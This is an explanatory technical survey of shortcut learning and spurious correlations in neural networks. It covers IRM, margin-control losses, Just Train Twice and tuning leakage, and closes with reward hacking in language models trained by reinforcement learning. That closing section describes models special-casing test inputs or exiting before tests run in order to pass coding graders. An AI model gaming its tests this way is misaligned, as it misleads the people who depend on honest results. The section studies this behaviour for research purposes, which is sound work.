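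*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports that retraining the last layer raised accuracy for waterbirds on land from 72.9% to 92.6%. On a set of skin photographs, where a coloured patch was the shortcut, accuracy for malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy for benign lesions without a patch fell considurably and overall accuracy fell slightly. The paper questions whether retraining removes every unwanted feature from the network's reasoning. *BiasFlow* (2026) similarly points out that high worst-group accuracy doesn't show that a network's internal features are free of the shortcut. If someone later fits another last layer on unbalanced data, it could use any shortcut that remains in those features.

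Some researchers had reported that retraining the last layer helps even when the held-out data are as unbalanced as the training data. That would be surprising for a distribution-optimal shortcut, because the new layer would have the same optimum as the old one. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, tested this by varying the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority's, separately for the training set and the retraining set, while keeping the total amount of data constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when its data were more balanced than the training data, and it did harm when they were less balanced.

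Hill and colleagues trace the earlier successes to hidden balancing. In one method, for example, the retraining loss gave more weight to examples that the original network handled badly, and these come disproportionately from the minority. The researchers had first suspected that fresh examples let gradient descent find a better max-margin classifier. But the new layer was still far from that classifier after ten times the usual number of steps, and a group's smallest margin did little to predict its test accuracy.

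### Using several environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs no annotation of the shortcut. It needs training data from several *environments*, such as hospitals or countries, and a record of which environment each example came from. The idea is that the core feature predicts the label equally well everywhere, while the shortcut's reliability varies. *Invariant Risk Minimization* looks for a representation Φ of the input such that a single classifier w on top of it is optimal in every environment:

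min over Φ, w of Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w minimises Rₑ(w∘Φ) for every e

Rₑ is the expected loss in environment e. Solving this exactly means solving one optimisation problem inside another, so in practice the method replaces the condition with a penalty:

min over Φ of Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ ‖∇w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

Φ now gives the prediction directly, and w is a single number that multiplies its output. If the gradient is zero, making the predictions slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in that environment.

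In Coloured MNIST, colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. A rule that follows colour with 85% confidence is therefore overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second, and its gradients are 0.087 and −0.087. A shape rule with 75% confidence is well calibrated in both, so its gradients are zero. But the colour rule's losses in the two environments add up to 0.85, compared with 1.12 for the shape rule. The penalty outweighs that difference only if its weight λ is above about 19, so with a mild penalty the model would still use colour.

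| Predictor | Training environments | Reversed colours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Standard training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Ideal shape rule | 75% | 75% |

IRM recovered most of the lost test accuracy without anyone specifying that colour was the problem. Its training accuracy fell by more than the necessary ten points, and someone who already knew about the colours would have done better by removing them.

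The method's guarantee covers linear models. With d input dimensions and a representation of rank r, it requires more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments, which is far more than most datasets have. Two environments were enough for Coloured MNIST, but the paper does not prove a similar result for nonlinear networks. If the shortcut is equally reliable in all the training environments, the penalty does not discourage the model from using it.

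Later tests on coloured digits were less encouraging. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical penalty can fail on variants of the task, most clearly when colour was the invariant feature and digit shape the unstable one. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) gave each label two possible colours and divided the data into environments in two ways. In one, each label's colours were in a 60:40 ratio in one environment and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than standard training with either division, while a greyscale classifier worked perfectly.

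### Why fitting every example conflicts with invariance

The IRM penalty also has little effect on a network that fits its whole training sample. When every margin is large, the loss and its gradient with respect to w are close to zero in every environment, whichever features the network uses.

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that the conflict goes beyond particular penalties. Their inputs have the form

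x = y·μ_c + θ·y·μ_s + noise

where μ_c is the direction of the core feature, μ_s is that of the shortcut, and θ sets the shortcut's strength and sign. There are two training environments with different values of θ. The *robust error* of a linear classifier is its highest error for any θ between −1 and 1.

They show that, for a wide range of sample sizes and values of θ, one can choose the dimension and the strengths of the two features so that two results each hold with 99% probability. First, a simple two-stage algorithm that does not have to fit every training example finds a classifier with a robust error as low as one likes. Second, any learning rule that separates the training data, even by a very small margin, produces a classifier with a robust error of at least 50%. This includes rules that are given each example's environment.

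In these cases, some classifier separates the data and ignores the shortcut. But the data has so many dimensions that the sample can't distinguish this classifier from the others that separate the data, so no learning rule can find it reliably. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, and it covers only linear classifiers. However, Wald and colleagues found in simulations that several popular methods for learning invariant predictors fit all their training data when the model is large enough. So anyone who applies IRM, reweighting or group DRO to a large network should check the training loss on minority examples, and stop training earlier or regularise more if that loss is near zero.

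### When invariance is the right aim

All the remedies so far try to make predictions independent of the shortcut. Veitch and colleagues use causal reasoning to work out when this is desirable. They call a predictor *counterfactually invariant* if its output would stay the same if the shortcut were different and everything else were unchanged. Nobody can observe that alternative in ordinary data, so they derive measurable conditions that an invariant predictor must meet.

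The condition depends on how the data arose. A film critic's rating influences the words of the review, so when a model predicts ratings from reviews, the label is a cause of the input. An invariant predictor's output must then be independent of the shortcut among examples with the same label. When a model predicts whether readers will vote a review helpful, the input is a cause of the label. In that case, if the shortcut and the label are associated only because they share a cause, such as the type of product, the output must be independent of the shortcut across the whole dataset.

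Enforcing the wrong independence condition can make a model worse. On Coloured MNIST, shape and colour indicate the same label in 67.5% of images, so a penalty on overall dependence would penalise the shape rule. A penalty on dependence within each label would not, because shape and colour are independent once the label is fixed. When Veitch and colleagues predicted product categories from reviews, penalising overall dependence on sentiment made the network more sensitive to swapped positive and negative adjectives. On MNLI, where annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, only the penalty within labels improved worst-group accuracy.

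They also prove when invariance helps in a new setting. The causal relations and the frequency of each label must stay the same, so that only the association due to shared causes or selective data collection changes. Under some further conditions on the causal structure, the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss then also has the lowest loss of any invariant predictor in the new setting. It has the lowest worst-case loss of all predictors, invariant or not, if no value of the shortcut guarantees a label and the association is *purely spurious*, which roughly means that the parts of the input that the shortcut influences carry no further information about the label.

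When the association isn't purely spurious, invariance discards evidence that would be useful everywhere. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. A predictor that must be invariant to sentiment can't use that detail, because sentiment influences it. Justifying invariance therefore requires a judgement about how the data arose, which can't be made from the training data alone.

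### Adapting the shortcut to the new setting

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood and colleagues, 2023) argues against discarding unstable features. When the link between colour and label reverses in Coloured MNIST, predicting the opposite of what colour used to indicate is right 90% of the time, while shape alone allows at most 75%. The difficulty is detecting the reversal without labels from the new setting.

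Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, first learns a predictor from the stable feature and uses it to label the new examples provisionally. It then measures how the unstable feature relates to these pseudo-labels and corrects for their errors:

P(Y = 1 | u) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | u) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

Here u is the unstable feature, Ŷ is the pseudo-label, and ε₀ and ε₁ are the pseudo-labels' accuracies on the two classes. Suppose shape provides pseudo-labels that are right 75% of the time for both classes. On the reversed data, the label that colour used to indicate will match the pseudo-label on 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 30% of images. The formula gives (0.30 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5 = 10%, which is colour's true reliability. Adding the two features' log-odds and adjusting for how common each label is then gives the optimal predictor for the new setting.

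The correction is exact if the stable and unstable features are independent given the label, the stable feature predicts the label better than guessing, the stable predictor is calibrated, and there are enough unlabelled examples. A weak stable predictor only increases the number of examples needed.

In a simulated task with the same 75%, 10% and 90% figures, standard training had 9.9% accuracy in the new setting, IRM had 74.9% and Stable Feature Boosting had 89.2%. On Coloured MNIST itself, Stable Feature Boosting reached 88.1%, close to the 89.9% of a network trained on labelled images from the new setting. It also reached 88.6% in a simulation that violated the independence condition, but it is not fully clear why.

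The gains were smaller on real images. In PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, adaptation raised accuracy on sketches from 69.7% to 71.8%. On a set of medical images, all the methods that Eastwood and colleagues compared did about equally well after proper tuning. The approach also needs a stable predictor to start from, so it relies on methods such as IRM and fails when they do.

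### When to keep the shortcut

If the model will only be used on data like its training data, removing a distribution-optimal shortcut makes the model worse. For example, the owners beside a half-hidden dog remain good evidence that it is a dog as long as dogs keep appearing with their owners.

Whether to follow the shortcut depends on how likely the correlation is to change and by how much. Suppose the only possible change on Coloured MNIST is the full reversal, with probability p. Following colour then gives an expected accuracy of (85 − 75p)%, which is higher than the shape rule's 75% if p is below about 13%. If colour may weaken gradually, following it remains better until its reliability falls below 75%. Labelling a small sample from time to time would show when that happens, and unlabelled data may be enough if the conditions for adaptation hold.

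This calculation weights all errors equally. A rule that follows colour is wrong on every minority image, even in training, while the shape rule is right on three quarters of them. If the minority images come from patients at a particular hospital or members of a particular group, higher average accuracy may not justify those errors, and the shortcut may need to be removed even though the correlation is stable.

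## What to do when the heuristic is suboptimal

When a better rule exists for the training distribution, a network can give up the shortcut without losing accuracy there, so the remedy only has to help training reach the better rule. How to do that depends on the loss on minority training examples. If the network has memorised them, the shortcut plus the memorised examples fits the training sample as well as the better rule does, and the remedy has to change which of the two solutions training produces. If the loss on them is still high, the remedy has to make the better rule easier for the optimiser to find.

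### Losses that stop rewarding large margins

Cross-entropy always rewards a larger margin, which favours a shortcut that raises most margins cheaply. Puli and colleagues replace it with *margin-control* losses, which fall as the margin grows to a chosen size and rise again beyond it. One of these is *spectral decoupling*, which comes from *Gradient Starvation*:

loss = log(1 + e^(−yf)) + λf²

Here f is the model's score, y is the label (+1 or −1) and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Since f² equals the square of the margin yf, the penalty adds a lot to the loss when the margin is large. With λ = 0.1, the loss on an example is lowest at a margin of about 1.18.

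Suppose the core feature contributes c to every margin, while the shortcut adds s to majority margins and subtracts s from minority margins. Under cross-entropy alone, the loss can approach zero with any ratio of s to c below 1, because c + s and c − s can both keep growing. Under spectral decoupling, the loss is lowest at c = 1.18 and s = 0, because a nonzero s moves at least one group away from the best margin.

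The other three losses have the same shape. One shrinks the score that enters the cross-entropy as the margin grows, one makes the loss rise again beyond a fixed margin, and one adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of f². Spectral decoupling reached 100% test accuracy within 5,000 passes on Puli and colleagues' linear data, where standard training never exceeded 50%. It also restored the curved boundary on the two crescents in *Gradient Starvation*.

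There are two explanations of why spectral decoupling works. *Gradient Starvation* analyses training using one variable per example, which measures how strongly that example still affects the weights. With ordinary weight decay, these variables influence one another, so a strong feature can suppress a weak one. With spectral decoupling's penalty on scores, they evolve independently. Puli and colleagues object that the paper's theory of starvation assumes nearly orthogonal examples. In their linear data, two examples with the same label and shortcut value have an inner product of about 101, plus noise, yet the penalty still works. Puli and colleagues attribute the penalty's success to equal margins.

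Equal margins are not always possible, however. When λ is very large, all scores are small and the cross-entropy is close to log 2 − yf/2. Up to a constant, the total loss is then λ(yf − 1/(4λ))², which is squared error with a small target margin. A linear model therefore still favours the larger groups when the examples are too scattered for equal margins, as happened in the linear networks that Lim and colleagues studied.

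The penalty also needs adjusting when one label is much more common than the other, as in Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. Pushing every margin towards the same value could lead the network to fit the common class first and memorise the rest. Both papers therefore use a separate target score for each class, which adds settings to tune. The penalty makes the model underconfident, since a margin of 1.18 corresponds to a confidence of only 76%. The model therefore needs recalibrating before anyone compares its held-out loss with another model's.

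### Results with and without group labels for tuning

Puli and colleagues compared these losses with standard training and with *Just Train Twice*, which trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. None of the methods used group labels in training. Each cell below gives two worst-group accuracies. For the first, the researchers chose settings and stopping points by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. For the second, they chose by the average of the accuracies on the two classes, which requires no group labels.

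| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 82.8% / 74.2% | 78.2% / 77.9% | 68.4% / 66.8% |
| Damped score | 79.4% / 70.8% | 78.6% / 74.8% | 69.6% / 65.6% |
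| Loss that turns at a fixed margin | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |

Every margin-control loss beat standard training on every dataset, with or without group labels. Just Train Twice depended much more on the labels. Without them, it did worse than standard training on CelebA and CivilComments.

On CelebA, using group labels in the validation data to select the model raised the worst-group accuracy of standard training by 15 points, and Just Train Twice added only 2.4 more. Selecting a good model without these labels is hard because blond men make up less than 1% of the data, so a ten-point gain on that group changes average accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. *Gradient Starvation* reports that spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40.4% to 83.2%, but that result also came from choosing four settings by worst-group performance.

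These figures come from only two runs per method, and the standard deviation for standard training on CelebA was 9.4 points. Baseline results also differ a lot between papers. Liu and colleagues, who introduced Just Train Twice in 2021, reported 86.7% for it on Waterbirds, compared with 71.7% here. The comparison is therefore better evidence that margin control helps than that it beats other remedies. Margin control was as fast as standard training, though, with both taking about 20 minutes per epoch on CelebA, compared with 80 for Just Train Twice.

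### Learning rate and weight decay

Tuning the optimiser's ordinary settings can achieve part of the same effect. Puli and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate and weight decay on CelebA. Standard training exceeded 60% worst-group accuracy with only two of them, while every margin-control loss exceeded 70% with all eight. However, they used group labels to tune the margin-control losses' own settings separately for each combination, so in ordinary use these losses may be less robust to the choice of learning rate and weight decay.

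In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) studied learning rates on tasks where the core feature determines the label. These included a version of Coloured MNIST without flipped labels, in which the colour did not match the label in 2.5% of the training images. They generally trained at a constant rate, without weight decay, until the network fitted every training example. Larger learning rates improved accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. They also improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA for a pretrained vision transformer.

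One proposed explanation for why large learning rates help concerns the early period when the network relies on the shortcut. Suppose its margin is m on majority examples and −m on exceptions, which make up 2.5% of the data. The exceptions contribute about 10% of the total loss at m = 1 and 95% at m = 5. Large learning rates make scores grow quickly, so the network becomes confidently wrong on the exceptions while it still depends on the shortcut. The exceptions then dominate the updates and push the network away from the shortcut. With a small learning rate, this effect is weaker, and the network can memorise the exceptions while keeping the shortcut.

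In support of this, Barsbey and colleagues found that test accuracy across learning rates closely followed the exceptions' peak share of the loss during training. But this correlation can't show that the share causes the differences in accuracy. Puli and colleagues propose nearly the opposite mechanism, in which large learning rates and strong weight decay keep margins from growing. Both explanations could be right, because Puli and colleagues' best CelebA model came from epoch 13 of a run with weight decay, long before the network had fitted everything.

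Barsbey and colleagues compared a large learning rate with changes to batch size, momentum, weight penalties and two other training methods. The large learning rate did about as well as or better than these alternatives on robustness, use of the core feature and how well the network could be compressed. Adding a weight penalty sometimes improved the results further. Weight decay alone is less dependable, since stronger decay increased reliance on the shortcut in Puli and colleagues' linear example. Raising the learning rate is an easy first experiment, though training becomes unstable if the rate is too high.

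### When the training loss stays high

Margin control does little to help a network that still gets its training examples wrong. The small Transformer that Bai and colleagues trained on four-digit multiplication was one such network, and it needed information about the intermediate steps.

One source of that information was an *auxiliary loss*, an additional training target that the final task doesn't require. In long multiplication, each answer digit depends on a running total, the sum of the relevant digit products plus the carry. For 12 × 34, the first total is 2 × 4 = 8, which gives the last digit. The next is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, which gives a 0 and carries 1. The final total is 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

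Bai and colleagues attached a small linear predictor to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to output the running total at every answer digit. The full objective was

L = L_answer + λ L_total

where L_total is the average squared error of these predictions. Accuracy rose from under 1% to 99%. The network first learned the digits at the two ends of the answer and then worked inwards.

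The auxiliary loss changes how training proceeds without favoring a less accurate network, because a network that multiplies perfectly can also predict the totals. Remedies for a distribution-optimal shortcut, by contrast, have to make training less likely to produce the predictor that is optimal on the original data. Designing an auxiliary loss requires already knowing a useful intermediate quantity, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that theirs applies only to this task.

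*Staged training*, the other method that worked for Bai and colleagues, supplies similar information through written steps, which the researchers removed eight symbols at a time. It probably works because each stage starts from weights that already solve a slightly easier version of the problem. The method requires worked solutions for the training examples but not at test time.

Pretraining is the most general option, since it can give the network useful features before it trains on the task. It may explain why a fine-tuned model with two billion parameters reached 95% on multiplication, although that model was also far larger. But pretraining doesn't ensure that the network will use the features it has. Puli and colleagues started all their Waterbirds and CelebA networks from pretrained weights, and standard training still produced the poor worst-group results above. Refitting the last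 layer on balanced held-out data helps to distinguish missing features from underused ones. If minority accuracy rises sharply, the network already had the core feature but was underusing it. If it stays low, better pretraining or an auxiliary loss is more promising.

### Using the first model's mistakes

Just Train Twice first trains an ordinary model for a limited time. The examples that this model misclassifies serve as an estimate of the minority group. A second model then trains on the same data, with the loss on those examples multiplied by a constant. If the first model trains for too long, it memorises the minority examples and no longer misclassifies them. For Waterbirds, Puli and colleagues tried 10, 20 and 30 epochs for the first model and multipliers of 20, 50 and 100.

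Giving exceptions more weight can also shorten a plateau. In the idealised one-neuron version of the XOR problem, the core feature overtook the shortcut after 59 units of time when exceptions made up 1% of the data, and after 13 when they made up 10%. Multiplying the loss on a 1% minority by 11 gives it 10% of the total weight, so by the same calculation it should also cut the time from 59 units to 13.

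*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) also starts with a deliberately biased model, but uses it to choose a small training set. After each epoch, the method reduces the weight of examples with high losses, so the model mostly learns whatever is easiest. It then freezes this model and trains a second one on the same data, adding the logarithm of the first model's probabilities to the second's scores. Since the first model already accounts for what the shortcut predicts, training pushes the second more toward the core feature.

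The method gives each example two scores, its average loss over the first model's training and its average loss over the second's. Each average is a substitute for a *memorisation score*, which takes more compute to calculate and measures how much less likely a model is to classify an example correctly when that example is missing from its training data. A high first score suggests that the shortcut points to the wrong label, while a high second score suggests that the core feature is hard to recognise. The method groups the examples by how their losses changed during the first model's training. It takes as many as it can from the group with high losses, then fills the remaining places from the other examples according to the second score.

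A standard network trained on the selected 10% of the data did much better on the worst group than one trained on everything:

| Dataset | All data | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| A version of Coloured MNIST | 56.6% | 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 73.2% | 79.4% |
| UrbanCars | 66.0% | 84.3% |

Fazla and Hashemi used no group labels, but average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%, presumably because the selection discards so many pictures. The selection size that balances the groups depends on the share of exceptions in the training data. In about 5% of the Waterbirds training pictures, the background doesn't match the bird. If the method finds all of them, they make up half of a 10% selection, and the background stops predicting the label.

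Both methods assume that the network learns the shortcut first. For very wide networks and a simplified model of the data, Fazla and Hashemi prove that this happens when

β_s(2α − 1) > β_c

where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α is the share of majority examples. For an initial period, the expected margin is then positive on every majority example and negative on every minority one. If α is 95%, the shortcut has to be at least 11% stronger than the core feature. If α is 75%, it has to be twice as strong.

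If the network learns the core feature first, the examples it gets wrong early on will be those whose labels contradict that feature, and giving them more weight could teach it the shortcut. In the watermark task of Marty and colleagues, 15% of images are mislabelled, so digit shape does not predict their labels, while colour and watermarks together predict every label, including the wrong ones. A first model that relied on shape would misclassify the mislabelled images, and giving them more weight would make the watermarks more useful.

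Label errors cause trouble even when the shortcut comes first. If 5% of examples contradict the shortcut and a random 2% of all labels are wrong, a model that uses only the shortcut will misclassify 6.8% of the examples, and 28% of those will be mislabelled. If only 1% contradict the shortcut, about two thirds of the mistakes will be mislabelled. This is a realistic concern for CelebA, where Puli and colleagues found visibly wrong labels among the errors of a model trained on balanced groups. Anyone using these methods should check a sample of the first model's mistakes before giving them more weight.

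### Spectral decoupling on Coloured MNIST

In the original Coloured MNIST, colour is a distribution-optimal shortcut, so we wouldn't expect a remedy for suboptimal heuristics to remove it. But in the *Gradient Starvation* experiment described earlier, spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the reversed test data to 68.4%, while training accuracy fell to 70.0%.

The penalty can't explain this by changing which label the best predictor favours, because it depends only on the size of a score. For every input, the best score still favours the more probable label, which is the one colour indicates when colour and shape disagree. A network that fully minimised the penalised loss over the training distribution would therefore follow colour, with 85% accuracy in training and 10% on the reversed data.

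The standard network and the one trained with spectral decoupling had both learned colour. On images with no digits and only reversed colours, each was right 9.4% of the time. The standard network's confidence in its answers was almost complete, while the other's was much lower. When both shape and colour were present, the spectral decoupling network usually responded more strongly to shape. This is an improvement for someone who wants predictions based on shape, but the training distribution gives no reason to prefer it.

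The preference for shape could come from the network's inductive bias, from the tuning, or from both. The researchers pooled the two training environments, so the network had no information that colour was less stable than shape. If colour were the core feature and shape the one whose relation to the label reversed, the pooled training data would be identical. The same procedure would then produce the same network, which would rely mainly on the wrong feature. The researchers therefore couldn't have determined from those data which feature the network should rely on.

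The tuning did contain that information. *Gradient Starvation* states that every method in its comparison was tuned on the test environment, and that one can't generally assume this is possible. For spectral decoupling, the researchers chose a penalty of 0.00002, switched on at step 450. They note that ordinary overfitting also began around then, so one might find that step without test data. But someone choosing between finished models by held-out accuracy on the training distribution would still have preferred one that followed colour, at 85%, to one at about 70%.

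Ten labelled images from the test environment are enough to reverse that choice, because a shape rule would beat a colour rule on them with a probability of more than 99.9%. The tuning therefore probably supplied the information that was missing from training, although the result also shows that the penalty can produce a network that relies more on shape than on colour.

### Just Train Twice on Coloured MNIST

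Just Train Twice can achieve an even more misleading success on this dataset. A first model that follows colour will misclassify the 15% of images where colour contradicts the label. If the second model's loss counts those images more heavily, the best predictor changes with the multiplier:

| Multiplier | Best predictor follows | Accuracy on reversed colours |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.9 | Colour | 10% |
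| Between about 1.9 and 17 | Digit shape | 75% |
| Above 17 | The opposite of colour | 90% |

Puli and colleagues tried only multipliers of at least 20 on photographs. On Coloured MNIST, a multiplier that large would produce a model that uses a new colour shortcut, scoring 90% on the reversed data but only 15% on the original distribution. A model using shape alone can't score above 75%, so a higher test score is a warning that a fixed model is exploiting the reversal.

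*The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and the Integrated Effect* (2022) attributes its surprisingly good results on the reversed data to its method's emphasis on the examples that a biased classifier finds hardest, which resemble the test images. The same problem would affect Fazla and Hashemi's selection on the original dataset. The 15% of images that contradict colour could fill the whole 10% selection, and colour would then predict the wrong label for every selected image.

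When the core feature determines the label, no reweighting of the training examples changes the best predictor. If the bird is always enough to identify the species, the rule that uses the bird has zero loss under any weighting of the pictures. A poor choice of weights can still harm a network trained on a finite sample.

### Information hidden in tuning

Papers that use Coloured MNIST have often chosen settings on shifted data. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* does this for its results there and describes the practice as far from ideal but hard to avoid. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) sets aside part of the reversed environment for tuning to prevent leakage. Tuning on separate images prevents a method from fitting the test examples themselves, but it still reveals that the colours reverse.

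*Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) found that models with higher validation accuracy on Coloured MNIST had lower accuracy after the shift. We should expect this when the shortcut is optimal on the training distribution. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites an earlier finding by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that most of the gains from specialised methods on this dataset disappear when model selection doesn't use the test environment.

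The effect of the model-selection data on accuracy varies. In *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025), one version of the method averaged 33.8% accuracy over three test environments when the researchers selected models on training-environment data, and 44.7% when they selected them on test-environment data. In one of the three environments, switching to test-environment data raised accuracy from 28.0% to 60.9%. Another version averaged about 46% with either kind of data.

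Some ways to choose settings are more defensible. The first version of that method averaged 44.1% when the researchers selected models by leaving out one training environment at a time, almost as high as when they used test data. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* uses a separate validation environment, where the correlation can be weaker than in training but need not match the test data. On Coloured MNIST, any environment where colour predicts the label correctly less than 75% of the time would favour the shape rule. Such an environment still provides information about the shift, and a fair comparison would give that information to every method.

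### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

A remedy that works against one shortcut can also make another more harmful. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) analyses this for linear models with several shortcuts. Suppose the core feature contributes 3 to the margin, the background 2 and a nearby object 4. If only the object is misleading, the margin is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 and the prediction is right. If a remedy then stops the model using the background, which had been partly offsetting the object, the margin is 3 − 4 = −1 and the prediction is wrong. Measuring accuracy separately for each combination of shortcuts would reveal the problem.

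| Diagnosis | Remedy | Information needed | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-optimal shortcut that may change | Balanced groups, counterfactual examples or several environments | Shortcut annotations, reliable edits or environment labels | No loss of performance on the original distribution, or a shifted score above what the core feature allows |
| Heuristic tied on the sample, with minority examples memorised | Margin-control loss or a larger learning rate | A core feature that determines the label, and preferably group labels for tuning | Similar training margins in all groups but high held-out loss on the minority |
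| Heuristic that the network learns first, with identifiable exceptions | Just Train Twice or memorisation-guided selection | Evidence that the shortcut comes first, and a suitable weight or selection size | Mostly mislabelled examples among the first model's mistakes, or a second model that reverses the shortcut |
| High training loss although a better rule exists | Auxiliary loss or staged training | A useful intermediate quantity or worked solutions | Auxiliary loss falls but the main loss doesn't |
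| Core feature missing from the network's representation | Better pretraining | Broader data that contain the core feature | Minority accuracy stays low after refitting the last layer on balanced data |
| Tie in population loss | Examples that separate the features | A decision about which feature is intended | Different optimisers or architectures still choose different features |
| Several shortcuts | A remedy that covers them together | Annotations or edits for each shortcut | Accuracy falls where another shortcut is misleading |

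## Applying the distinction to language models trained by reward

Developers train many language models partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model responds to a task, a *grader* (a program or another model) gives the response a score called the reward, and training updates the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The counterpart of population loss is the *expected reward*, the average score over all training tasks and the responses the model might give to each.

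We can classify an unwanted behaviour by comparing its expected reward in training with that of the intended behaviour. If the unwanted behaviour earns more, it corresponds to a distribution-optimal shortcut, and more effective training will strengthen it. If it earns less, it is a suboptimal heuristic. If both earn the same, something other than the reward determines which one the model learns.

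*Reward hacking* usually means scoring well in a way the developers did not intend, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Some people use the term only for exploiting a faulty training reward. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* points out that this narrower definition makes faulty scoring the cause by definition. The broader one also covers cheating that training never rewarded, so it does not assume a particular cause.

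### A model that generates its own training data

In supervised learning, the training distribution stays the same whatever the network does. In reinforcement learning, the data depend on the model's *policy*, the probabilities it gives to possible responses, so every update changes the data for the next one, as *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. An image classifier that relies on the background is still trained on composite pictures of waterbirds on land, but a language model trained by reward learns from a better way of solving a coding problem only if it tries it.

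A simplified equation shows the consequence. If a strategy has probability p and expected reward r, and the policy's current average reward is r̄, a training step of size η changes p by

Δp = η p (r − r̄)

A strategy with zero probability stays at zero, however large r is. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a more general version, in which learning from one response also changes the probability of others. A model can therefore reach a new strategy through similar ones, but this effect does little to help it reach a strategy unlike anything it already does.

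*Exploration failure* occurs when a model doesn't learn a better strategy because it rarely or never tries it. If a training run samples 64,000 responses and the better strategy has a probability of one in ten million per response, it has a 0.6% chance of appearing at all. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that early reinforcement learning mostly samples tokens (the units of text a model writes) that the model has already explored, rather than the best ones, and that a collapse in the variety of tokens can make further training useless or harmful.

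A low-reward strategy can also be a temporary stage of training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that training moves from simple policies that earn less to complex ones that earn more. In a small simulated grid world, the shortfall from the best possible reward dropped in sudden steps as the policy became more complex.

### A coding grader before and after repair

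Suppose a grader gives a program a reward of 1 if it passes a few visible tests and 0 otherwise, and some of the tests are wrong. The developers later correct the wrong tests and add hidden tests with new inputs. A special-cased program returns the expected output for each visible test.

| Grader | Honest attempt passes | Special-cased answer passes | Advantage of special-casing |
|---|---|---|---|
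| Original | 60% | 95% | +0.35 |
| Repaired | 70% | 5% | −0.65 |

With the original grader, special-casing earns the most reward. If we measure training in units of step size times number of steps, each unit multiplies the odds of special-casing by e^0.35, or about 1.4. A model that starts by special-casing 5% of the time reaches 50% after 8.4 units. One that starts at one in a million needs 39 units, and may need far more in practice because it has to sample the behaviour first.

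With the repaired grader, the same behaviour is a suboptimal heuristic. A model that special-cases 95% of the time falls to 50% after 4.5 units. But if only one response in a million is now an honest attempt, a run with 64 responses per step will produce one only about every 16,000 steps. Until then, the model keeps receiving a reward of about 0.05 per task when it could receive 0.70.

Average pass rates can hide differences between tasks. Suppose honest attempts pass the original tests on 98% of the easy half of the problems and 22% of the hard half, while special-cased answers pass on 95% of each half. The policy with the highest reward solves the easy problems honestly and special-cases the hard ones. Special-casing an easy problem is therefore a fault of learning, because honest attempts earn more reward on those problems even under the original grader.

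The starting model also matters if the objective includes a penalty for moving away from it. A common penalty is 0.1 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trained and starting policies. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of special-casing by e^3.5, or about 33. A model that starts at 5% should end at about 64%, whereas one that starts at one in a million should stay near 0.003%. As with the ridge penalty, when we judge whether a policy is optimal, we should say whether we mean for the reward alone or for the penalised objective.

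One can make the comparison for a real model by prompting it to try each behaviour and scoring the responses with the training grader. With 200 responses of each kind, the standard error of the difference in the first row would be about four percentage points, so a 35-point advantage would be easy to detect.

### Hacks that earn more

The clearest cases are environments where an honest answer can't succeed. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses one based on *ImpossibleBench*, an earlier benchmark. It contains 103 coding problems whose test cases the researchers made incorrect, so a program that does what the problem asks fails. A program can still pass by returning the expected outputs for the test inputs, or by exiting before any test runs. Hacking earns more reward by design, and a patched version serves as a control.

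*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained models on maths and coding tasks with loopholes, such as a hint in the prompt or a flaw in the grader, and compared them with models trained without loopholes. It classifies a model as hacking only once its reward exceeds that of the model trained without the loophole. Hacking models therefore earn more reward by definition, but the fact that models met this criterion shows that these hacks increased reward.

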